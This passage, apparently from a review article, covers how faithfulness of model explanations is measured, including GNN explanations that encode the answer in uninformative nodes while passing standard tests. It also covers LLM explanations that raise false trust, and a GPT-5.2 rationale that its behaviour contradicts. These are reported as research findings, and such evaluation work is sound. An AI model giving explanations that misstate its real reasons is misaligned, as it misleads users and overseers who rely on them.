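They do not say that either deletion or silencing is correct in general. If a chemist wants to know what the GNN would predict for a molecule without a certain bond, deletion suits the question better, though the resulting molecule may be chemically impossible. If a developer wants to know what the GNN learned through that bond, silencing is more suitable. They recommend reporting which was used, along with the output, the class and the unit of removal, and running both tests when the question favours neither. This makes a score interpretable but doesn't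 resolve the disagreement. It also means that some published results in which one explainer outperforms another could reflect a match between the explainer's software and the test's.

### Measures that reverse each other's rankings

Researchers who agree on how to remove an edge still have to decide which edges to remove and how to measure the effect. Azzolin and colleagues show that the usual measures for GNNs have a common form. For sufficiency, it is

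$$\text{Suf}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G'}\left[d\left(f(G), f(G')\right)\right]$$

where $R$ is the explanation, $G'$ is an altered graph that still contains $R$, and $d$ is the difference between the GNN's outputs. Fidelity− uses one altered graph, with everything outside $R$ gone, while Robust Fidelity uses many. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some GNNs and graphs, changing only the choice of altered graphs can move the score by its entire range.

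Their practical demonstration is weaker. They compared three GNNs that select a subgraph before predicting. When they replaced the unselected part with one from another graph and also removed random edges, LECI beat GSAT by 81 to 78. When they only removed random edges, GSAT beat LECI by 84 to 82. The ranking changed, but gaps of two or three points are about as large as the variation between training runs.

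They give stronger evidence that common necessity measures often can't detect irrelevant edges in an explanation. For example, suppose a GNN with one layer classifies the node at the end of a long line of nodes. Only the nearest edge can affect the prediction. One explainer marks just that edge, and another marks the whole line. Fidelity+ deletes every marked edge, which cuts off the end node in both cases, so both explanations get the same score. Robust Fidelity deletes each marked edge with the same probability however many there are, so it can't distinguish them either.

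The repair is to delete a fixed number of marked edges, set in proportion to the average graph size in the data set. If the test deletes two edges and only one edge matters, it will delete that edge half the time when the explanation has four edges, but only a tenth of the time when it has 20. Azzolin and colleagues tried this on GSAT's explanations for an artificial data set. When they enlarged the explanations from the top 30 per cent of the graph to the top 90 per cent, the repaired score fell from 54 to 34, while the Robust Fidelity score rose from 18 to 21.

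Requiring a perfect score under every possible change would not settle the disagreement. Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly faithful if no change to the part of the graph it leaves unmarked affects the output, and every change to the part it marks does. They prove that if a GNN represents any two different graphs differently, the only strictly faithful explanation of a graph's label is the whole graph. That explanation would be the same whatever weights the GNN had learned, so it would fail the randomisation tests.

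Shanklin and colleagues prove that three measures, infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can each reverse another's ranking of explainers. Their invented model takes four features and gives the input a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. When only two features remain, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. Three explainers each assign importance scores to the features, and the tests of sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each explainer's two highest-scoring features.

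| Importance scores | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency gap (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

In this example, infidelity is computed by removing one feature at a time. The scores in the first row match the effects of these removals exactly, so that explanation ranks first on infidelity. But it ranks last on sufficiency because features 1 and 2 are almost useless by themselves. The second row ranks first on sufficiency because features 2 and 3 preserve the most of the original score. The third row ranks first on comprehensiveness because removing features 3 and 4 leaves only features 1 and 2, with a score of 1.

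Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model isn't especially odd. The example shows that reversals are possible and that the measures can disagree however carefully researchers calculate them. It doesn't show how common reversals are in real models.

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons for such disagreements: researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, make one idea precise in different ways, or measure the same quantity with different errors. They argue for the second. Everyone agrees that an explanation must make an accurate claim about the model, but a highlight alone doesn't show which claim is intended. Marking "nothing fresh" could mean that the prediction depends on the phrase, that the phrase is enough for the prediction, or that the phrase matters more than any other. Each claim needs a different test. On this view, faithfulness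 isn't fully defined until someone specifies what the highlight is supposed to claim, and that depends on what people will use the highlight for.

This account of the table is convincing, because the three measures there test three different claims, but it doesn't account for every disagreement. If a classifier loses confidence because a text breaks off mid-sentence, the score is misleading whichever claim the developer meant to test. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices, such as what to substitute for a removed feature, could be either a matter of meaning or a source of error. Their framework also covers only tests that keep the model fixed, so it leaves out ROAR.

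Accepting several valid measures also lets people choose the most flattering one. Azzolin and colleagues warn that a bank certifying its own explanations could do this, and say that it must not withhold the settings it used. Stating the claim before computing any scores would be another safeguard.

### Explanations that only encode the answer

*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs? (2023)* concludes that self-explaining GNNs are hard to call faithful by design, even though the component that makes the prediction works from the selected subgraph. Their faithfulness varied with the data set, and comparing them with a completely uninformed baseline made this even clearer.

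This is partly because information leaks from the unmarked part of the graph. Azzolin and colleagues (2025) point out that many of these GNNs never reduce the unmarked edges' scores to exactly zero, and that some add up the values of all the nodes at the end, including the unmarked ones. When they made the final step count only the explanation, faithfulness improved in 10 of the 15 cases where they expected it to help.

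Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) show in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* that a worse failure can occur without a leak. In their artificial data set, each graph contains red and blue nodes, and the label is "positive" if there are more blue nodes than red. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, unconnected to anything. Because these two nodes appear in every graph, they carry no information about the label.

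The selecting component can count the red and blue nodes and encode the answer in the node it passes on, choosing violet if there are more blue nodes than red and green otherwise. The predicting component then returns "positive" for violet and "negative" for green. The model is always right, and its explanation is always a single green or violet node. A user would conclude that the model relies on green and violet nodes, although it relies entirely on red and blue ones.

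For film reviews, the code could be to highlight a comma for "negative" and a full stop for "positive", if every review contained both. A highlighted full stop would look as absurd here as it did with the earlier classifier, but the explanation would be false, whereas it was true of the earlier classifier because that one relied on full stops.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that five published self-explaining GNN designs can reach the best possible value of their training objectives with such explanations. Those objectives therefore don't prevent this outcome, though the proof doesn't show that training will usually lead to it.

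Standard tests can miss the problem. Take a graph labelled "negative", with the green node as its explanation:

- If a test keeps only the green node, there are no red or blue nodes left. Red and blue are tied at zero, so the selecting component picks green again and the answer stays "negative". The explanation looks sufficient.
- If a test deletes edges but no nodes, the counts stay the same and so does the answer.
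- If a test removes the green node, the predicting component no longer receives its code and the prediction changes. The explanation looks necessary.

To find out how often measures make this mistake, Azzolin and colleagues planted false explanations in three GNN designs and counted how many each measure rejected. For sufficiency, they rejected an explanation if any permitted change to the unmarked part altered the prediction. For necessity, they rejected it if any permitted change to the explanation left the prediction the same. They gave measures that use random changes 50 tries per explanation.

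The table gives the percentage of false explanations rejected, as a range across the three designs. The digits are handwritten numerals turned into graphs of image patches, and MUTAG is the set of 4,337 molecules. The sentiment texts each contain one added comma and one added full stop. A dash means there were no edges to remove.

| Measure | Red and blue nodes | Digits | MUTAG | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
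| Fidelity− | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Fidelity+ | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Robust Fidelity− | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Robust Fidelity+ | – | 61–75 | 61–65 | – |
| Swapping the unmarked part | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Deleting a fixed number of marked edges | – | 44–55 | 53–57 | – |
| Changing the importance scores | 5–50 | 91–95 | 55–69 | 23–42 |
| Extension Sufficiency Test | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

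A perfect measure would score 100 everywhere. Swapping the unmarked part does very well on the digits and MUTAG but almost never works on the red and blue nodes, probably because the test takes the replacement from a graph with the same label, so the majority colour stays the same. Robust Fidelity−, a repair for out-of-distribution inputs, fails there because it never removes nodes.

The Extension Sufficiency Test in the last row is Azzolin and colleagues' own proposal. It keeps the explanation and tries many combinations of the other nodes and edges, looking for the largest change in the output:

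$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\left(f(G), f(G')\right)$$

In practice, the test randomly deletes about half of the nodes outside the explanation, then about half of the remaining edges outside it, and repeats this 50 times. If removing some of the blue nodes turns a blue majority into a red one, the prediction changes and the test exposes the green or violet explanation. A graph with 60 blue nodes and 20 red ones will almost always keep its blue majority, which may be why the test catches only about half of these cases. With many more tries, it caught about 65 per cent of them for one of the designs.

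This repair can also raise false alarms, because many of the altered graphs are unlike the training data and a single strange result is enough to reject an explanation. Suppose each alteration has a 2 per cent chance of changing the prediction merely because the graph looks odd. If the alterations are independent, testing 50 of them will wrongly reject a faithful explanation 64 per cent of the time. Testing more would catch more false explanations but also reject more faithful ones, so the repair makes the out-of-distribution problem worse. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they think deceiving a user is worse than raising a false alarm.

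A high rejection rate on false explanations also doesn't show that a test is good, since a test that rejected everything would score 100 per cent. Results from models without planted explanations are reassuring on this point. Azzolin and colleagues trained the same three designs with their usual objectives, choosing settings that favoured small explanations. The table gives some of the results, in per cent.

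| Data set and model | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Rejected by Fidelity− | Rejected by Robust Fidelity− | What the explanations highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes, SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 | 77.6 | Green and violet nodes |
| Red and blue nodes, DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | 27.7 | 30.3 | Green and violet nodes |
| Digits, SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | 95.5 | Background |
| Digits, GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.3 | The digit |
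| MUTAG, SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | 61.9 | 50.3 | Single atoms |
| Sentiment, DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | 37.8 | 14.4 | Punctuation and common words |
| Sentiment, SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 4.4 | Emotional words |
| Sentiment, GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | The whole text |

Degenerate explanations, as Azzolin and colleagues call them, therefore arise without anyone deliberately introducing them. The researchers' settings made this more likely, especially for DIR, which they restricted to 1 per cent of the nodes in the red and blue graphs and 10 per cent in the sentiment texts, much smaller shares than the original version keeps. But a developer who wants compact explanations might well choose similar settings, and the high accuracy would not reveal the problem.

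The evidence is strongest for the red and blue graphs, where the green and violet nodes cannot be the reason for the label. It is weaker for MUTAG because cutting a molecule in half at random produces something unlike any real compound, so some of those rejections could be false alarms. The test also can't detect irrelevant material in an explanation. Like other sufficiency tests, it gives a perfect result to a highlight that covers the whole text, as the last row shows.

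Other false explanations look plausible. In a further experiment with planted explanations, Azzolin and colleagues added coloured patches to the digits, with a different colour for each numeral. The trained GNNs highlighted the digit and its immediate surroundings, as a person would expect. When the researchers swapped the colours, accuracy fell from about 100 per cent to 0.1 per cent for one GNN and 3.4 per cent for the other, so both relied heavily on patches that their explanations left out. A grader would probably have approved nearly all of these explanations. Robust Fidelity− rejected none of the first GNN's explanations and 16 per cent of the second's, Fidelity− rejected 51 and 45 per cent, and the Extension Sufficiency Test rejected 51 and 54 per cent. Even the best of these measures failed to reject almost half.

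## Whether people can use explanations to predict a model or find its faults

A developer who believes that a classifier relies on "nothing fresh" should expect it to label "The cast is likeable and the script feels fresh." as positive. If the classifier relies on the full stop instead, it will label the sentence negative, and the developer will see at once that the explanation was misleading.

In forward simulation, people use explanations to predict a model's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines counterfactual simulation as a test in which people see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of that input. Both tests measure more than whether people find an explanation convincing, because the developer can check their predictions by running the model, without anyone having to know the correct explanation.

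People can predict a good model's output by working out the right answer themselves, a weakness of prediction tests that the experiments on belief bias had to control for. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions, so that this strategy would score only 50 per cent. As a baseline, they also had people make predictions after seeing the same examples without explanations. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) found that none of the five kinds of explanation it tested clearly helped people predict a text classifier's output on new examples.

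The explanation can also reveal the prediction that people are asked to guess. If an explainer always marks evidence for the predicted label, a reader who sees "nothing fresh" marked can guess "negative" without knowing how the classifier works. Researchers can prevent this by showing explanations only during practice, or by choosing a task in which the highlight doesn't reveal the label.

### An experiment with explanations of known correctness

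Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, ruled out both shortcuts and varied only how correct the explanations were. They recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each person saw jagged lines and predicted whether an AI would put each line in Class A or Class B.

Each line had 200 points of random ups and downs, with one 30-point feature added. The feature was a peak in Class A and a valley in Class B. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people couldn't easily tell which one mattered. Nobody has prior beliefs about such lines. A heat map marked where the feature was but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so people still had to look at the line.

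Baer and colleagues simulated the AI by treating the class of each line as its decision, so they knew the correct explanation and could make worse ones by moving the highlighted region sideways. The region overlapped the feature by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. At 70 per cent, it was nine points out of place. The heat maps otherwise looked alike. Each person was randomly assigned one of these levels for the whole experiment and saw 20 practice lines with feedback, then 20 test lines without it. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50 per cent.

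| Correctness of the explanations | People | Average accuracy | People who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70 and 55 per cent correctness than at 100, and significantly lower at 70 than at 85. The comparison between 85 and 100 was inconclusive, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. Accuracy did not fall significantly further between 70 and 55, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of 10 points or more.

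They infer from this that explanations stop being useful below some threshold between 100 and 70 per cent. But people in the 70 per cent group were only 4.4 points above guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Accuracy had fallen by 6.6 and 8.1 points over the first two steps down. A steady decline that stops at chance would produce much the same results, so the experiment is better evidence that correctness matters than that there is a threshold.

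The averages also hide large differences between people. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 people correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 test lines (80 per cent), while many others did little better than guessing. In the 70 and 55 per cent groups, nobody scored above 75 per cent. Less correct explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to use them.

Some people predicted well without being able to say what the AI was doing. Of the 23 good predictors in the fully correct group, 12 described the peaks and valleys, nine described a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. Wrong rules in the experiment included the line's overall trend and the position of the highlighted region. Perhaps these people had learned something they couldn't put into words, as Baer and colleagues suggest. Conversely, in the 85 per cent group, nine of the 17 people who described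 the right rule scored below 80 per cent. Across the whole experiment, about one person in nine described the heat map but not the line underneath, so the format may have confused them.

People were poor judges of their own understanding. In the fully correct group, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 40 per cent of people in the 70 per cent group and 37 per cent in the 55 per cent group, where hardly anyone could predict it. Ratings on five statements about the explanations correlated with accuracy in the fully correct group (0.28 to 0.43), mainly among the people who predicted well. In the other groups, the correlations were mostly near zero. Such ratings are hard to use in practice because a developer who doesn't know whether the explanations are correct can't know whether the ratings are informative.

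Everyone in the experiment saw a heat map, so we can't tell whether a 55 per cent correct map is worse than no map. A real explainer may make different mistakes, such as scattering importance over many unrelated points. And because the simulated AI was always right, the experiment doesn't show what people do when a correct explanation reveals that the AI had a bad reason for its answer.

### Why earlier studies of images found no link

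Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the classifier's label and confidence, so the task did not test forward simulation, which requires people to predict the label. Some also saw a heat map, and others saw the three most similar training photographs with that label.

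On everyday objects, people with GradCAM heat maps were right 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for people who saw only the confidence score. People did about as well (72.1 per cent) with a program that highlights the most noticeable object without using the classifier. They did better with the similar photographs (76.1 per cent). On dog breeds, which most people know less about, no explanation improved on the confidence score alone.

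Nguyen and colleagues then compared people's accuracy with three common scores for heat maps and found correlations between −0.12 and 0.22. People could recognise many of the objects without help, and often judged a label correctly when the heat map missed the object. All three scores measure how well a heat map matches a box that a person drew around the object, so they measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Later researchers have nevertheless cited the correlations as evidence that faithfulness scores don't predict human performance.

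Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, came closer to testing faithfulness. In their forward simulation experiments, 1,150 people learned to predict image classifiers on three tasks. Participants saw five images with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted its output for seven new images without heat maps, and repeated this process twice with new examples. The usefulness of an explainer was

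$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy of people who practised with its heat maps}}{\text{accuracy of people who practised without heat maps}}$$

combined over the three rounds. A score above 1 means that the heat maps helped. In the first task, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. The second involved leaves from two plant families, and the third involved two species of fox that the classifier often confused. For the dogs and foxes, half of the classifier's predictions were wrong, so knowing the animals was no advantage. For the leaves, the researchers relied on most people knowing little botany.

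| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covers patches in turn) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

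In the last round with huskies and wolves, people who had practised with GradCAM heat maps correctly predicted 84 per cent of the model's outputs, compared with 63 per cent for people who had practised without heat maps. None of the explanation methods helped people predict the outputs for the foxes.

Colin and colleagues compared these scores with a measure of faithfulness, which removes the highest-ranked pixels to test whether the model needs them. They found at most a weak, possibly negative, relation. In the two tasks where heat maps helped, the least useful explanation methods were among those with the best faithfulness scores. They conclude that focusing too heavily on faithfulness seems to make explanations less useful.

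The design can't support that conclusion, because the explainers differed in more than their faithfulness. Some heat maps were much simpler than others, and for huskies and wolves the simplest were the most useful. Baer and colleagues add that real explainers often differ only slightly in faithfulness, and that these studies didn't control those differences. There were also only six explainers per task, and out-of-distribution images can distort a removal test's ranking. Moving a single kind of heat map by a set amount avoids these problems but requires an artificial task. The two results are compatible, because correctness helps when everything else is equal, but other differences between real explainers can easily outweigh it.

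Colin and colleagues explain the failure with foxes more convincingly. A heat map shows where the classifier found its evidence, but not what the evidence was. If it marks a fox's ear, the reader still doesn't know whether the ear's shape, size or colour mattered. Across their tasks, explainers were less useful when the regions they highlighted looked similar in both classes. Baer's participants faced a simpler form of the same difficulty. The heat map showed them where to look, but they had to discover for themselves that the direction of the bump mattered.

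### Finding a fault that nobody has mentioned

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task, like the full stop in the film reviews. Developers often hope that explanations will expose such cues. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), some of whom also worked on the randomisation tests, examined whether explanations do this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

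The researchers trained image classifiers on data in which a cue always accompanied one class. In one case, they put a hospital's tag on every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. They then added the cue to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes. They counted the classifier as relying on the cue if more than 85 per cent of these images switched to the cue's class. For a normal classifier, fewer than 10 per cent could switch for any cue tested.

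In the user study, 200 people judged dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. One group knew there might be spurious cues and the other did not. All participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| What people saw | Normal classifier, not warned | Normal classifier, warned | Faulty classifier, not warned | Faulty classifier, warned |
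|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Concept scores were the only explanations that led people to reject the faulty classifier, and they did so only when people had been given a warning. TCAV, which produces these scores, measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user has defined with example images, such as "hospital tag". It can therefore expose a cue only if someone has already thought to test for it.

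The heat maps were still of some use, since they seem to have made people less confident in the faulty classifier. People who saw only predictions rated it 4, while those with heat maps rated it 3 and the normal classifier 4. But a 3 is neutral, and a neutral rating would not stop a hospital from using the faulty classifier.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heat maps numerically, using the SSIM. On X-rays with a visible tag, the faulty classifier's maps matched a map of the tag alone fairly well, with scores from 0.65 for the plain gradient to 0.81 for guided backpropagation. But the normal classifier's maps for the same images also resembled the faulty classifier's maps, with scores from 0.51 to 0.68. A developer who already suspected the tag could see it highlighted and wrongly conclude that a sound classifier relied on it. Guided backpropagation, which tends to outline whatever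 is in the picture, produced the maps that best matched the tag, but its maps for the two classifiers were also the most alike. When the cue was a blurred background, the heat maps didn't reliably reveal it even to someone who knew about it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It argues that some explainers may be effective for detecting unknown cues, and it proposes a way to compare different kinds of explainers on this task. However, a person could still miss a cue even when the explanation contains enough information to reveal it.

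In the husky and wolf task, people seem to have noticed a cue without being told about it. The cue was easier to notice because the background was visible and people saw many of the classifier's mistakes. They also had to predict the classifier's output, which gave them a reason to look for its rule. People who are asked only whether a classifier seems reliable have less reason to look for one.

### Explanations in words

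Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose that states both what the evidence was and where it was, whereas highlights show only where. Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about whether this helps.

In Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, people judged answers to hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow an argument but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Each of the five conditions had 25 people. Some people saw R1's reasoning trace, the text it produces before answering, or a summary of that trace. Others saw an argument for the answer, written by a second model that received only the problem and the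 answer, or arguments both for and against it.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | – |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
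| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

The last column shows how often people thought the explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The argument written by the second model scored highest, at 83 per cent, although that model had no access to R1's reasoning. People mistook a convincing argument for an account of how R1 reached its answer.

The evidence that such arguments raise false trust is weaker. People accepted 58.0 per cent of wrong answers with the argument and 54.2 per cent without it, but each condition included only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the difference is about four judgements and could easily be chance. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which was highest when people saw no explanation. People accepted more answers of both kinds with the argument, and the increase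 was larger for right answers. Only arguments both for and against an answer led people to accept clearly more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone, though this difference is also small for a study of this size.

People's reported trust in an AI may not match how much they rely on it. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), 80 people guessed whether songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest, then saw suggestions from a fake AI that was right half the time. Half of the participants also received invented explanations based on a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Fewer of these people followed the suggestions, yet they reported more trust in the AI. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, so this is more a reason for caution about self-reports than a finding about invented explanations. A master's thesis by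 Aziz (2026), *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, also supports this caution, since its eight participants trusted explanations of wrong hate-speech labels almost as much as explanations of right ones.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable result with counterfactual simulation. They asked 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease and to explain their answers. Other language models then predicted what the first model would answer for a similar case, which differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. They did this once with the explanation and once without it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

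$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain, and Acc is the accuracy of the predictions. If explanations raised accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, the NSG would be 6/20, or 30 per cent. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the 18 models' explanations had NSGs of between 11 and 37 per cent and raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points.

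The predictors were not people, so the study shows that the explanations contain useful information, but not that people would find it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth tested both people and language models before and after they saw explanations, and Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive.

Much of the gain may not come from a model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The NSG fell only from 30.2 to 28.0 per cent for the Claude models, and from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 models. The drop was consistent across all five families of models, which suggests that they have some knowledge of their own reasons. But most of the gain came from a description of a sensible approach to the question. The test therefore shares a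 weakness with earlier forms of forward simulation, since such a description will help predict any model that approaches the question sensibly.

The two studies can both be right because they tested different things. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a man of 45 does not have heart disease, and the explanation is that he is too young. A reader can use the explanation to predict that the model would probably give a different answer for a man of 70. But the same explanation may also persuade the reader that the wrong diagnosis is right.

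The favourable result is also an average. Mayne and colleagues found that between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, were followed by a wrong prediction from all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it would avoid taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Someone who read only the first explanation, which sounds principled, would have had no reason to doubt it.

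## Using faithfulness measures together with human review

A developer can test whether a classifier's prediction depends on the phrase "nothing fresh" by deleting it from the review and running the classifier again. The test doesn't show whether the prediction should depend on the phrase. That is obvious for film reviews, but it takes a toxicologist to judge whether a mutagenicity model is right to rely on an amino group, and a lawyer to judge whether a lender may rely on an applicant's postcode.

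| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the prediction depend on the marked part? | Remove the part and run the model again |
| Is the marked part enough for the prediction? | Keep only that part and run the model again |
| Does the explanation depend on what the model learned? | Compare it with the explanation for a model with random weights |
| Does the model's reliance on this part make scientific sense? | Ask a specialist |
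| Is the reliance lawful and acceptable? | Ask a lawyer and the people it affects |
| Can the intended reader understand the explanation? | Have readers use it to predict the model's outputs |

Faithfulness measures and human review can give sharply different results. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, and used two explainers to extract the passages behind its predictions. One legal expert marked the passages in ten cases that seemed to support the court's finding. A second expert then judged whether the passages selected by the explainers and the first expert supported a violation, and whether they were sufficient to establish one. The explainers had strong faithfulness scores, but the classifier's reasons differed substantially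 from those of the experts.

The scores are less impressive than they sound, because both explainers choose passages by criteria close to the ones the scores measure. Ten cases and one judge are also a small sample. But if the scores are right, the experts' disapproval points to a fault in the classifier, which a better explainer wouldn't fix. Without the scores, the fault could have been in either the classifier or the explainer. *BAGEL* notes that a low plausibility score can generally come from the model or the explainer, and that the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

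### Screening explanations before people see them

One way to combine measurement and review is to run automatic checks first and show people only the explanations that pass. *Towards Automated Evaluation of Explanations in Graph Neural Networks* proposes this order to reduce the cost of user studies. Its checks look for independent support, so if a GNN predicts that two celebrities are married, a program might search for a news report of the wedding. This is a good way to check the prediction, but the GNN could have reached it without that evidence, so a screen for explanations also needs a test that runs the model.

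In the earlier invented example, graders approved 80 per cent of the 50 faithful explanations and 70 per cent of the 50 unfaithful ones, so their approval raised the probability that an explanation was faithful only from 50 to 53 per cent. Suppose a removal test first rejects 40 of the unfaithful explanations and, by mistake, 5 of the faithful ones. Of the 55 that remain, 82 per cent are faithful. If the graders then review these and approve at the same rates as before, 84 per cent of the explanations they approve are faithful. Nearly all the improvement comes from the removal test, which leaves the graders free to consider whether what the model relies on is acceptable.

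*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) describes REX, a method for rejecting low-quality explanations. On explanations that people had rated, REX accepted fewer poor ones than competing methods at every rejection rate. Methods designed to reject unreliable predictions did about as well as chance, so a prediction's uncertainty is a poor indicator of its explanation's quality.

However, the ratings came from human annotators, who could only identify importance scores that looked wrong to them. They found an average of 1.8 such scores in the explanations rated low and 0.7 in those rated high. A screen that reproduces these ratings therefore favours explanations that look plausible. For the classifier that relies on full stops, it would probably reject the correct explanation before a developer saw it.

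Evaluators can also keep every explainer and report their scores side by side. *BAGEL* does this for faithfulness, sparsity, plausibility and the ability to find planted connections, and its designers intend it for use before trials with people. The table gives some of its results for one GNN on film reviews. The last column shows agreement with the words people marked. GradCAM was developed from CAM.

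| Explainer | Sufficiency gap (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Agreement with people (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| GradCAM | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| CAM | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.56 | −0.01 | 0.46 |

Someone who saw only the last column would prefer CAM to the plain gradient, although removing the words CAM marked had almost no effect on the prediction. GradCAM's agreement score was 0.67 for all four GNNs in the benchmark, which is odd for a method that is supposed to reflect the model. It also came last on a second measure of agreement, although it seems to do well in every column here. A single plausibility score can therefore be as unreliable as a single faithfulness score.

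*BAGEL* measures sparsity by the entropy of the importance scores, which avoids choosing a cut-off. Lower entropy means a more concentrated explanation. The entropy is 0 if one word has all the importance, and log 4, or about 1.39, if four words share it equally.

### Language models as substitute graders

Specialists are expensive, so researchers have tried replacing them with language models. Namazov and colleagues asked three language models to judge the same 30 sets of legal passages that their second expert had judged. The best agreement with the expert was only fair, which is too low for a model to take the expert's place. The sample was small, and a different task might give a better result.

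*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses "agent" models instead of people to predict another model's output. One agent learns from inputs with the highlighted parts added, and another learns from the inputs alone. The paper uses the difference between their F1 scores as a proxy for how useful the highlights would be to people, citing earlier evidence that such scores correlate with people's ratings of usefulness.

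The agent also sees the highlights at test time. According to the paper, this is safe because highlights only repeat words from the input. But the choice of words can still reveal the label, as it can to human readers. Even a perfect agent would only measure how well highlights help with prediction, and developers would still need people to judge whether the model's reasons are acceptable.

### One mutagenicity prediction from start to finish

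The following procedure combines methods that researchers have used separately. It is not a published protocol, and its numbers are invented. A GNN trained on the 4,337 molecules gives one molecule a 0.91 probability of being mutagenic, and an explainer marks the three atoms of a nitro group.
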